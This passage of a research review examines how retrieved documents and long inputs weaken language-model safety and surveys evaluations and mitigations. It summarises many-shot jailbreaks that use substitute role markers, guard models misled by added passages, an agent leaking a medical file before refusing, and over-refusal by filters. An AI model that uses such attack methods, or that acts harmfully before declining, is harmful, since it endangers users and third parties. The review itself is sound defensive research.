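ShieldGemma's 0.2% for fraud is one response out of 400. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of these policies clearly covers a scam. The five models look about twice as unsafe on financial crimes as on assault when Llama Guard is the judge, but more than 30 times as unsafe on assault as on financial crimes when ShieldGemma is.

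A vote among several judges doesn't fully solve this. For fraud, the two-of-three rule in effect required Llama Guard and WildGuard to agree, because the third judge almost never flagged anything. A developer should first check that each judge's policy covers the harms that matter for the product.

The broad results hold despite these disagreements. The differences between document conditions were much the same with each judge, so the finding that oracle documents raise the unsafe response rate doesn't depend on the choice of judge. Small changes, such as the slight rise in Phi-4's unsafe response rate with on-topic documents, are less certain.

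Labels seem to be more reliable when the question is more specific. It is easier to tell whether a response names a particular method than why a model declined. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a response contained the information in a reference answer, its kappa with two human reviewers was 0.90 and 0.92. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted refusals by their reason, the kappas were 0.71 and 0.73.

### Why a judge needs to see the documents

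Suppose a user uploads an article on network security and asks how attackers get in. A good answer may repeat the attacks that the article describes and explain how to stop them. A judge that sees only the question and the answer may mistake this for a hacking guide. *LongSafety* gives a similar example of an evaluator's mistake, and its three-part judge is meant to prevent such mistakes. The first part reads only the instruction and lists risks, the second summarizes what in the long text is relevant to the request, and the third gives a verdict based on the list and the summary, without reading the full text.

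The team tested this judge on 500 responses, half of them safe, that crowd workers had labeled:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 83.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 86.0% |
| ShieldLM-14B | 87.0% |
| Three-part judge without the summarizer | 89.6% |
| Full three-part judge | 92.0% |

Dividing the work among three copies of GPT-4o mini raised the model's accuracy by 6 percentage points. The summarizer accounts for 2.4 of those points, or 12 responses out of 500. The human labels were uncertain, since the crowd workers' labels were consistent for only about 82% of the responses. The team reviewed the rest by hand.

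The reported scores also imply that the judge wrongly called about 29 of the 250 safe responses unsafe (12%) but missed only about 11 of the 250 unsafe ones (4%). If it made mistakes at the same rate on a system that never gave an unsafe response, it would still report an unsafe response rate of 12%. The error rate would probably be lower on plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. Even so, a judge can be accurate enough to compare models that fail half the time but too inaccurate to measure a rate near 1%.

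*LongSafety* also changed the judge between the two settings it compared, removing the summarizer when a model received no long text. Part of the measured fall in safety could therefore come from the change of judge, as well as from the stricter scoring rule for long inputs.

Showing a judge the raw documents can also change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that can screen requests and responses for harm, including Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which other researchers used as judges in the retrieval experiments. Each model judged the same response twice, once with the user's question alone and once with five Wikipedia passages added to the question. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same, but it changed in 8.4% of cases on average.

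People checked 150 of the changed verdicts and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. The documents therefore made about 5.4% of all verdicts wrong and corrected about 3.0%, a net loss of roughly 2.4 percentage points. A single passage caused most of the changes, and for four of the five models, relevant passages caused more changes than random ones. Judges thus seem to share this weakness with the models they assess.

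The ranking of the judges by stability also depended on the task. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five when screening requests, where the added documents changed 24% of its verdicts, but it was the most stable of the three Llama Guard models when screening responses. A developer should therefore test a judge on the task it will perform, with the kind of documents the product uses.

These results do not rule out giving judges context. *LongSafety* gave its judge a short summary written with the request in view, whereas She and colleagues gave theirs the full text of five passages retrieved for the question. No experiment has compared the two methods directly. Until one does, a reasonable precaution is to run the judge with and without a summary of the documents and have a person read the responses where the verdicts differ.

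### What a refusal rate leaves out

Counting refusals avoids some arguments about what is harmful, but a refusal rate can be just as misleading, partly because an agent may act before it refuses. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to send a colleague's medical file to a newspaper. The assistant opens the file, copies it into a draft email and then declines to send it. The run counts as a refusal, even though the private information is now in the user's drafts folder.

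Hadeliya and colleagues found few delayed refusals of this kind, but a single harmful action may matter more than the refusal that follows it. Agent tests should therefore record what the agent does at each step and count a run as a failure if the agent caused harm before it stopped.

A model may also refuse because it is confused. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as padding grew to 200,000 tokens but less often at 800,000, while its task performance kept falling. A steady increase in caution would not produce that pattern. Hadeliya and colleagues question the value of a refusal rate when nobody can identify what triggered the refusals. The same doubt applies to the missing-information refusals that are common in RAG systems.

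Refusal counts also depend on how researchers detect refusals. GPT-5 often declined a task by proposing a harmless alternative, and the usual judge missed these refusals. The team used a stronger judge and a stricter prompt for GPT-5 alone, which made its count more accurate but less comparable with the other models' counts. They also reached some models through an intermediary service that may apply its own safety filters, so some refusals may have come from the service rather than the model.

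### Guidance published in 2026

Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on some of these problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to define what they are measuring before they start, match the conditions of real use, and check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

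The document mainly covers tests of ability. It leaves out tests of refusal, of agents and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the research on supplied context uses these kinds of tests. For applications built on language models, the document refers readers to a starter kit from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, is closer to what the operator of a finished product needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method that an organization can use to design its own assessment of an AI system, including systems that contain agents. The method is for planning tests, so the organization still has to choose the requests and decide what counts as a failure. NIST took public comments until October 6, 2026.

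In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced an earlier draft on benchmark tests of language models and acknowledged that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

### A test procedure for one system

Suppose a garden retailer runs an assistant that answers questions using its pesticides' safety sheets. The assistant can also search the web and remember facts about customers. The same sheet can help a customer protect a dog or poison one, so the retailer first needs a written policy. The assistant should explain how to dilute and store a product, and what to do if a pet has eaten some. It should not help anybody harm an animal. Writing the policy before the test, with examples, prevents the testers from redefining failure after they see the results.

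Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart that uses the same information. A request for a way to secretly poison a neighbor's dog could be paired with "My dog may have eaten slug pellets. What signs should I look for?" If the assistant refuses both equally often, its refusals are poor evidence that it recognizes harm.

Next, the testers run each request without documents, then with oracle, on-topic and random documents. They test each of these conditions under two instructions, the retailer's own ("answer only from the safety sheets") and one that also lets the model use its own knowledge. If they used only the first instruction, they could mistake "the sheets do not cover this" for a safety refusal.

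To measure the effect of length, testers pad each set of documents with unrelated text to perhaps 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 tokens. They pad the harmless requests the same way to detect when the assistant has simply stopped working. If they also try placing the request both before and after the documents, they should score the two orders separately.

The testers also switch search and memory on and off, in all four combinations. Live search results change from day to day, so the testers should save the pages the assistant opened and later supply the same pages without search. This separates the effect of the pages from that of the search tools. To test memory, they could store an unrelated fact in one test account ("has a greenhouse") and a relevant one in another ("is in a dispute over a neighbor's barking dog"). The second fact should make the assistant more careful.

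There are 80 combinations of settings, before counting the different memories. These come from ten inputs (no documents, or three kinds of document at three lengths each), two instructions, and four combinations of search and memory. With the usual 5% threshold, 80 comparisons would produce about four false alarms even if none of the settings affected safety. The retailer could use a modest number of requests to find the settings that look worst, then test those again with new requests.

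The main test should include the product's filters and safety instructions, since customers will use the system with them in place. A second run without the filters shows whether the model declined on its own or a filter blocked its answer. If the retailer changes the model, the instructions or the documents, the old result may no longer apply.

Several judges with different policies should then label the responses. People should read every response that any judge flags, as well as a random sample of the rest. At least two people should read the difficult ones, because the *LongSafety* crowd workers often disagreed.

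Repeating each run shows how much the answers vary, which a single run, as in RAG-Safety-Bench, cannot. But repeats add much less information than new requests. If n requests run m times each, and results for the same request have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent results is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 346 requests, three runs and a correlation of 0.8, the test has 1,038 results but only about as much information as 399 independent ones. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a more flexible way to estimate uncertainty that can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST illustrates the method with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

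### How many requests are enough?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unsafe response rate rose from 0.3% without retrieval to about 1% with it. For an assistant that receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, that would be the difference between 300 and 1,000 unsafe answers. To detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, a test needs about this many requests in each setting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

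The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 0.3% and 1%,

n = 7.84 × (0.002991 + 0.0099) / 0.000049 ≈ 2,060

Even with 2,060 requests in each setting, the testers should expect only about 6 unsafe answers in one and 21 in the other. The formula is approximate with such small counts, and a common correction raises the number to about 2,340. Larger differences need far fewer requests:

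| Unsafe response rates to tell apart | Requests in each setting (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 0.3% and 1% | 2,060 |
| 0.3% and 3% | 345 |
| 0.3% and 9.2% | 86 |

The 346 questions in the balanced version of RAG-Safety-Bench are therefore just enough to detect a tenfold rise from 0.3%. The 5,592 questions that An and colleagues used are enough to detect the change in Claude. Testing the same requests with and without documents would reduce the number needed to detect that change to about 1,100, if every request that fails without documents also fails with them.

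These numbers assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If it caught every unsafe answer but wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, the two rates would appear as 2.3% and 3.0%, and the test would need about 8,550 requests in each setting, roughly four times as many. Having a person review the flagged answers would take less work than running the larger test. At an apparent rate of 3%, a test with 2,060 requests produces about 60 flagged answers, which one person could read in a day.

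Even if a system gives no unsafe answers to n independent requests, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of unsafe answers to requests of that kind is below about 3/n. For 346 requests that limit is almost 0.9%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%.

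## Trials of mitigations

Developers can change the documents a model receives, its instructions, its training, or what happens to its answers. In the trials so far, filtering documents barely helped, and safety prompts restored a little under half of the refusals lost to retrieval. Training the model further and filtering its finished answers had much larger effects, but both methods have important limits.

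### Removing unsafe documents

A document filter is a classifier that checks each retrieved page and removes unsafe ones before they reach the model. In An and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, even a perfect filter would have lowered Llama-3-8B's unsafe response rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

Filtering search results had a similarly small effect in an actual trial. *SafeSearch* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 search agent only to answer questions correctly, then removed unsafe documents from its search results. The unsafe response rate on StrongREJECT fell from 36.3% to 35.2%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Skipping the search instead whenever the agent wrote an unsafe query lowered the rate to 31.1%. Neither filter stops the agent from using what it learned in training.

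A filter can also miss the pages it is meant to catch. When Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their web pages, it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act. It also flagged 18.8% of the pages that argued against one. Removing pages that argue against harmful acts might make answers safer, because these pages also raised harm scores, but users would lose the warnings.

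Many existing filters are designed to remove noisy, poisoned or prompt-injected passages. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG defenses, describes some that compare the retrieved passages with one another and others that detect when one passage has an unusually strong influence on the answer. An ordinary encyclopedia article on the right subject would probably pass both tests.

### Shortening documents

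RAG systems often shorten pages to save space. Nawal and colleagues tested whether two common ways of doing this also remove whatever weakens refusals. One replaced each page with a summary by GPT-4o. The other split the page into overlapping chunks and kept those that best matched the harmful request.

Summaries reduced the rise in the average harm score from 0.86 points to 0.58, but with chunks the rise was 0.88. Chunking was unlikely to help, because it selects the passages closest to the harmful subject. A summary leaves out details but keeps the subject, and the subject seems to cause much of the problem.

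These were ordinary web pages. Shortening might help more with the very long inputs that made Llama models steadily less safe in the length tests.

### Fetching the page before the request

Nawal and colleagues' own remedy, DEFER, changes when the document arrives by splitting the user's message into two turns. The model first receives only a harmless instruction to fetch a page, and it receives the harmful request once the page is in its input.

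The reasoning is that a model which has already fetched a page for a harmful request has started on the task, and then becomes less likely to refuse. DEFER lowered the average harm score across eight open models from 2.66 to 2.44. The score with no page was 1.80, so DEFER removed about a quarter of the rise:

(2.66 − 2.44) / (2.66 − 1.80) ≈ 26%

Part of the drop in the score comes from having an extra turn. When the team added an unrelated harmless exchange before the usual combined request, the score fell about a third as much as it did with DEFER.

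Pasting the page's text into the prompt gave an average of 2.47, almost the same as DEFER's. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by having ordinary software fetch the page, though this didn't help every model. DEFER did not reduce accuracy on trivia questions. It lowered harm scores in five of six commercial or larger models, but raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.37 points.

DEFER suits an assistant that opens links pasted by users. A search agent can't easily use it, because the agent needs the request to decide what to search for.

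### Safety prompts

A safety prompt is easy to add because it changes only the instructions. Yu and colleagues prompted their agents to make two checks. Before searching, an agent had to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns, and then make the query more neutral or explain why it couldn't proceed. After writing an answer, it had to check for errors, bias and ethical problems and revise the text.

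The results varied widely between models. The table shows refusal rates and safety scores for the Agno web agent on SafeArena, the set of harmful tasks for web agents. Each cell lists the values for the bare model, the agent, and the agent with the safety prompt, in that order.

| Model | Refusal rate | Safety score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 → 0.62 → 0.79 | 4.71 → 4.18 → 4.50 |
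| Gemma3-4B | 0.88 → 0.61 → 0.79 | 4.44 → 3.79 → 4.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 → 0.57 → 0.73 | 4.59 → 4.06 → 4.46 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.86 → 0.57 → 0.55 | 4.16 → 3.25 → 3.79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.90 → 0.67 → 0.65 | 4.82 → 3.75 → 3.60 |

Llama and GPT-4o-mini regained most of their lost refusals, while Qwen regained none. Mistral refused no more often with the prompt, but its answers became considerably safer, which counting only refusals would miss. The safer answers are consistent with the second check having improved the text.

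Yu and colleagues list the failure of safety prompts among their main findings. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that prompts mitigate the loss of refusals without eliminating it. Their published figures support the milder statement. Across all 60 combinations of model, agent and test set, the prompt raised refusals in 50 and lowered them in 9. Retrieval had reduced the refusal rate by an average of 21.8 percentage points, and the prompt restored 10.0 of them:

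10.0 / 21.8 ≈ 46%

On the two harm sets, the prompt also restored about 41% of the lost safety score. But the refusal rate returned to the bare model's level in only 2 of the 60 cases. In one of the worst cases, the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusals on XSTest from 85% to 76% when the model searched Wikipedia.

The bare models had no safety prompt, and adding one might have made them safer too. The prompt may therefore have closed less of the gap between models with and without retrieval than these figures suggest. The control with harmless requests used the ordinary web agent, so it can't show whether the prompt caused needless refusals. A developer could reasonably add such a prompt, but would have to test it on the model they use.

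### Rewarding safe searches as well as safe answers

*SafeSearch* is a training method for search agents that rewards safe queries, because unsafe ones were associated with harmful answers in the team's early tests. In those tests, always adding documents was usually less safe than letting the untrained agent decide whether to search. With the 7B Qwen model, for example, unsafe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 14.3% for the model alone to 27.3% with the agent and 51.0% with automatic retrieval.

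The team also concluded that training an agent only for usefulness makes it more harmful. One reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, did raise the 7B agent's rate to 36.3%, but another, GRPO, lowered it to 20.0%. Yang and colleagues had likewise found that search training barely changed refusals of plain requests, so the harm seems to depend on how developers do the training.

*SafeSearch* mixes about 79,000 ordinary questions with 12,000 harmful requests. On ordinary questions, the agent earns a reward for a correct answer. On harmful requests, leaving out a small penalty for formatting errors, the reward with PPO is

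reward = 0.5 × (A + 0.01 × Q)

- A is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe. If it is safe, A is a helpfulness score from 1 to 4.
- Q is the total score for up to three queries, with 1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. Each later query counts 10% less than the one before.

Suppose a user asks how to secretly track a partner's phone. The agent searches for the law on stalking and writes a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3. Its reward is 0.5 × (3 + 0.01) = 1.505. If it had searched for hidden tracking apps and then written the same answer, its reward would have been 0.5 × (3 − 0.035) ≈ 1.483. A curt but safe refusal with a score of 1 earns about 0.5, so the reward encourages the agent to help where it safely can.

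The table gives unsafe response rates after training with PPO. The last column is accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages.

| System | Mixed harmful requests | StrongREJECT | Jailbreak prompts | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, bare model | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 19.7% |
| 7B, usefulness only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 38.3% |
| 7B, *SafeSearch* | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 39.8% |
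| 7B, *SafeSearch* without Q | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 37.7% |
| 3B, usefulness only | 51.4% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 34.7% |
| 3B, *SafeSearch* | 14.3% | 15.0% | 48.9% | 33.4% |

*SafeSearch* reduced the 7B model's unsafe responses by 93 to 99% compared with training only for usefulness, and made the agent safer than the bare model. For the 3B model, the reduction was 45 to 76%, and nearly half of the jailbreak prompts still worked.

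The query score had a noticeable effect despite its tiny weight. One reason may be that training applies it at the end of each query, so the agent gets direct feedback on which searches were unsafe.

Much of the improvement may come from searching less. The usefulness-only agent searched on 68.6% of StrongREJECT requests, and the *SafeSearch* agent on only 4.9%. Avoiding a search is a sensible response to a harmful request, but a model in a fixed RAG system receives documents without requesting them. The trial doesn't show how well the trained model would refuse in that situation.

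The same judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, supplied the safety rewards during training and measured safety afterwards, so the agent could have learned to satisfy that judge's standards. A test with a different judge would be more convincing. The usefulness tests consisted of factual questions and did not measure whether the agent now refuses legitimate questions about crime or medicine. The team did not train models larger than 7B, and its agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web.

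### Safety examples with long inputs

If refusals weaken because safety training used mostly short requests, training on longer ones should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with their *LongSafety* dataset, which has about 17,000 examples in three kinds of scenario:

- The text is harmless but the question is misleading or harmful, such as a request for false claims about a political figure.
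- Part of the text is harmful, such as dangerous information inserted into a long document.
- All of the text is harmful, such as a collection of conversations in which an assistant gives harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Each training example ended with a safe response. They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The four options usually represented misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, noticing the danger but answering unsafely, and answering safely.

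| Model | Safe option, before | Safe option, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8% | 52.2% |

All six models improved, but even the best chose the right option only about two-thirds of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Huang and colleagues write that every model improved in all three scenarios, but their results show that Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 52.5% to 43.5% when part of the text was harmful.

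To find out whether the long texts themselves mattered, the team made a second version of the dataset with the same questions and responses but without the long texts. They mixed each version with ordinary long-input training data and trained two models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% with the short version and 54.5% with the long one, compared with 43.2% before training. The short version therefore produced

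(50.4 − 43.2) / (54.5 − 43.2) ≈ 64%

of the improvement. The share for Qwen2.5-7B was about 62%. Long safety examples do seem to add something, as Huang and colleagues conclude, but most of the gain did not depend on them.

Training on the dataset appears to do little harm to the models' other abilities. On average, scores for general knowledge and for understanding long texts rose slightly, but these tests don't measure mistaken refusals of sensitive but legitimate work. Choosing a safe option from a list is easier than writing a safe answer, so the benefit in a real conversation could be smaller. Huang and colleagues give one example of free writing, in which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B explained hacking techniques before training and declined afterwards.

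### Training against many harmful examples

Ackerman and Panickssery tested two remedies for prompts filled with harmful example exchanges. One is input cleaning, in which the company hosting the model strips the special markers for "user" and "assistant" from anything a user submits. This makes the invented exchanges look less like real earlier turns, but an attacker can still write substitutes such as "(Assistant)".

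The other remedy was fine-tuning on about 4,000 training examples. Some contained many harmful exchanges followed by a proper refusal. Half of these used real markers, and the rest used substitutes. Other training examples were ordinary conversations, which helped the model keep its normal abilities. The table shows the share of appropriate responses from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over two judges, at the largest number of examples tested (28 for the third set and 48 for the others).

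| What the examples showed | No remedy | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults to the user | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, although the training examples came from only two sources. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the power law's flatter slope to including substitute markers in training, because without them the model did not learn to resist new kinds of attack.

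The team estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on the first set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is a quarter of Llama 3.1's full context window, so an attacker could fit far more examples. On the other three sets, the fine-tuned model showed no such downward trend.

Fine-tuning made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the model could still learn a new task from examples. Its scores on a standard conversation test did not change significantly. But when judges compared responses in ordinary long conversations, they preferred those of the original model 53% of the time and those of the fine-tuned model about 20% of the time. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. The team expects a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to fix this.

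Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adjusting the model's activations to help it better distinguish its own text from the user's. Every version either had no effect or disrupted normal responses. Activation capping, by contrast, had reduced persona jailbreaks without an overall loss of ability.

### Filtering the finished answer

An output filter checks the model's answer and blocks it if it looks unsafe, whatever the cause. Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the filter and gave it each harmful request together with the answer. In their main experiment, which had no filter, 47.1% of answers were harmful when the model had fetched a page and 28.7% when it had not. After filtering, the rates were 5.1% and 3.6%.

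Nawal and colleagues stress that fetching a page still raised the rate by 42% in relative terms. But the difference shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 1.5, and the filter appears to have stopped nearly 90% of the harmful answers. Adding DEFER cut the difference to 0.7 points. For a developer who cares about the total number of harmful answers, this is one of the most effective remedies tried.

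The filter had a false-positive rate of 21 to 25%. Every answer in this test responded to a harmful request, so the false positives were presumably refusals, warnings and other acceptable replies. The rate for everyday questions may be much lower, but a developer would need to measure it before using the filter, because an assistant that blocked more than a fifth of ordinary answers would not be useful.

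### Should the filter read the documents?

A filter can also read the request and the page together before the model answers. Llama Guard 3 stopped 86.1% of harmful requests this way and none of 488 harmless ones. When Nawal and colleagues replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarize the page, the filter stopped only 35.0% of the requests.

They treat the drop as a weakness, because dangerous pages can get through the filter when the request looks innocent. But the filter would often be right to let the request through, since some of the pages argue against the harmful act and anyone may want a summary of them. The result does show that the filter relied mainly on the request. It would probably do worse when a user's intent is clear only from the request and page together.

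Reading documents can also make a filter less reliable. She and colleagues found that adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to a harmful request changed an average of 10.9% of verdicts across five guard models. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong, so the guards missed more harmful requests. With harmless requests that sounded dangerous, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. The passages seem to make the guards more likely to call both kinds of request safe.

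She et al. tried two general fixes. Giving GPT-OSS-120B more room to reason reduced the rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B often used up its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. An instruction to ignore the documents reduced changes for all five guards when they screened responses, but for only three when they screened requests. With the instruction, a larger share of the changed verdicts on requests went from right to wrong for four of the five guards.

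The simplest solution is to withhold the documents from the guard, as in the output filter above. The guard may then misclassify an accurate summary of a sensitive document as new harmful content, so this approach suits a public assistant better than one used by a law firm.

### The remedies side by side

The effects in this table come from different tests and measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. "Strength" means the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

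| Remedy | Effect | Cost in usefulness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe documents | Unsafe responses fell by 0.6 to 1.9 points | Up to 3 points of accuracy on HotpotQA | Moderate: two small models, and the Wikipedia estimate agrees |
| Summarize pages | Harm score still 0.58 above its level without a page, compared with 0.86 for full pages | Loses detail | Weak: one trial |
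| Fetch the page before the request | Removed about a quarter of the rise in harm | None on trivia questions | Moderate: eight open models, but harm rose in DeepSeek-V3 |
| Safety prompt | Restored about 46% of lost refusals | Unknown | Moderate: five models, with inconsistent results |
| *SafeSearch* training | 93 to 99% fewer unsafe responses in a 7B model, 45 to 76% fewer in a 3B model | Little or none on factual questions | Moderate: large effect, but one judge for training and testing |
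| Long safety examples | Safe choices rose by 3 to 15 points | None on general tests | Moderate: six models, but only multiple-choice questions |
| Fine-tuning against many examples | At least 96% appropriate responses at the largest number of examples tested (28 or 48) | Judges liked its style less in ordinary conversations | Moderate for short attacks, weak for long ones: one 8B model |
| Output filter | Harmful answers fell from about 47% to 5% | Blocked 21 to 25% of acceptable replies to harmful requests | Moderate: large effect, but one filter and no test on ordinary use |
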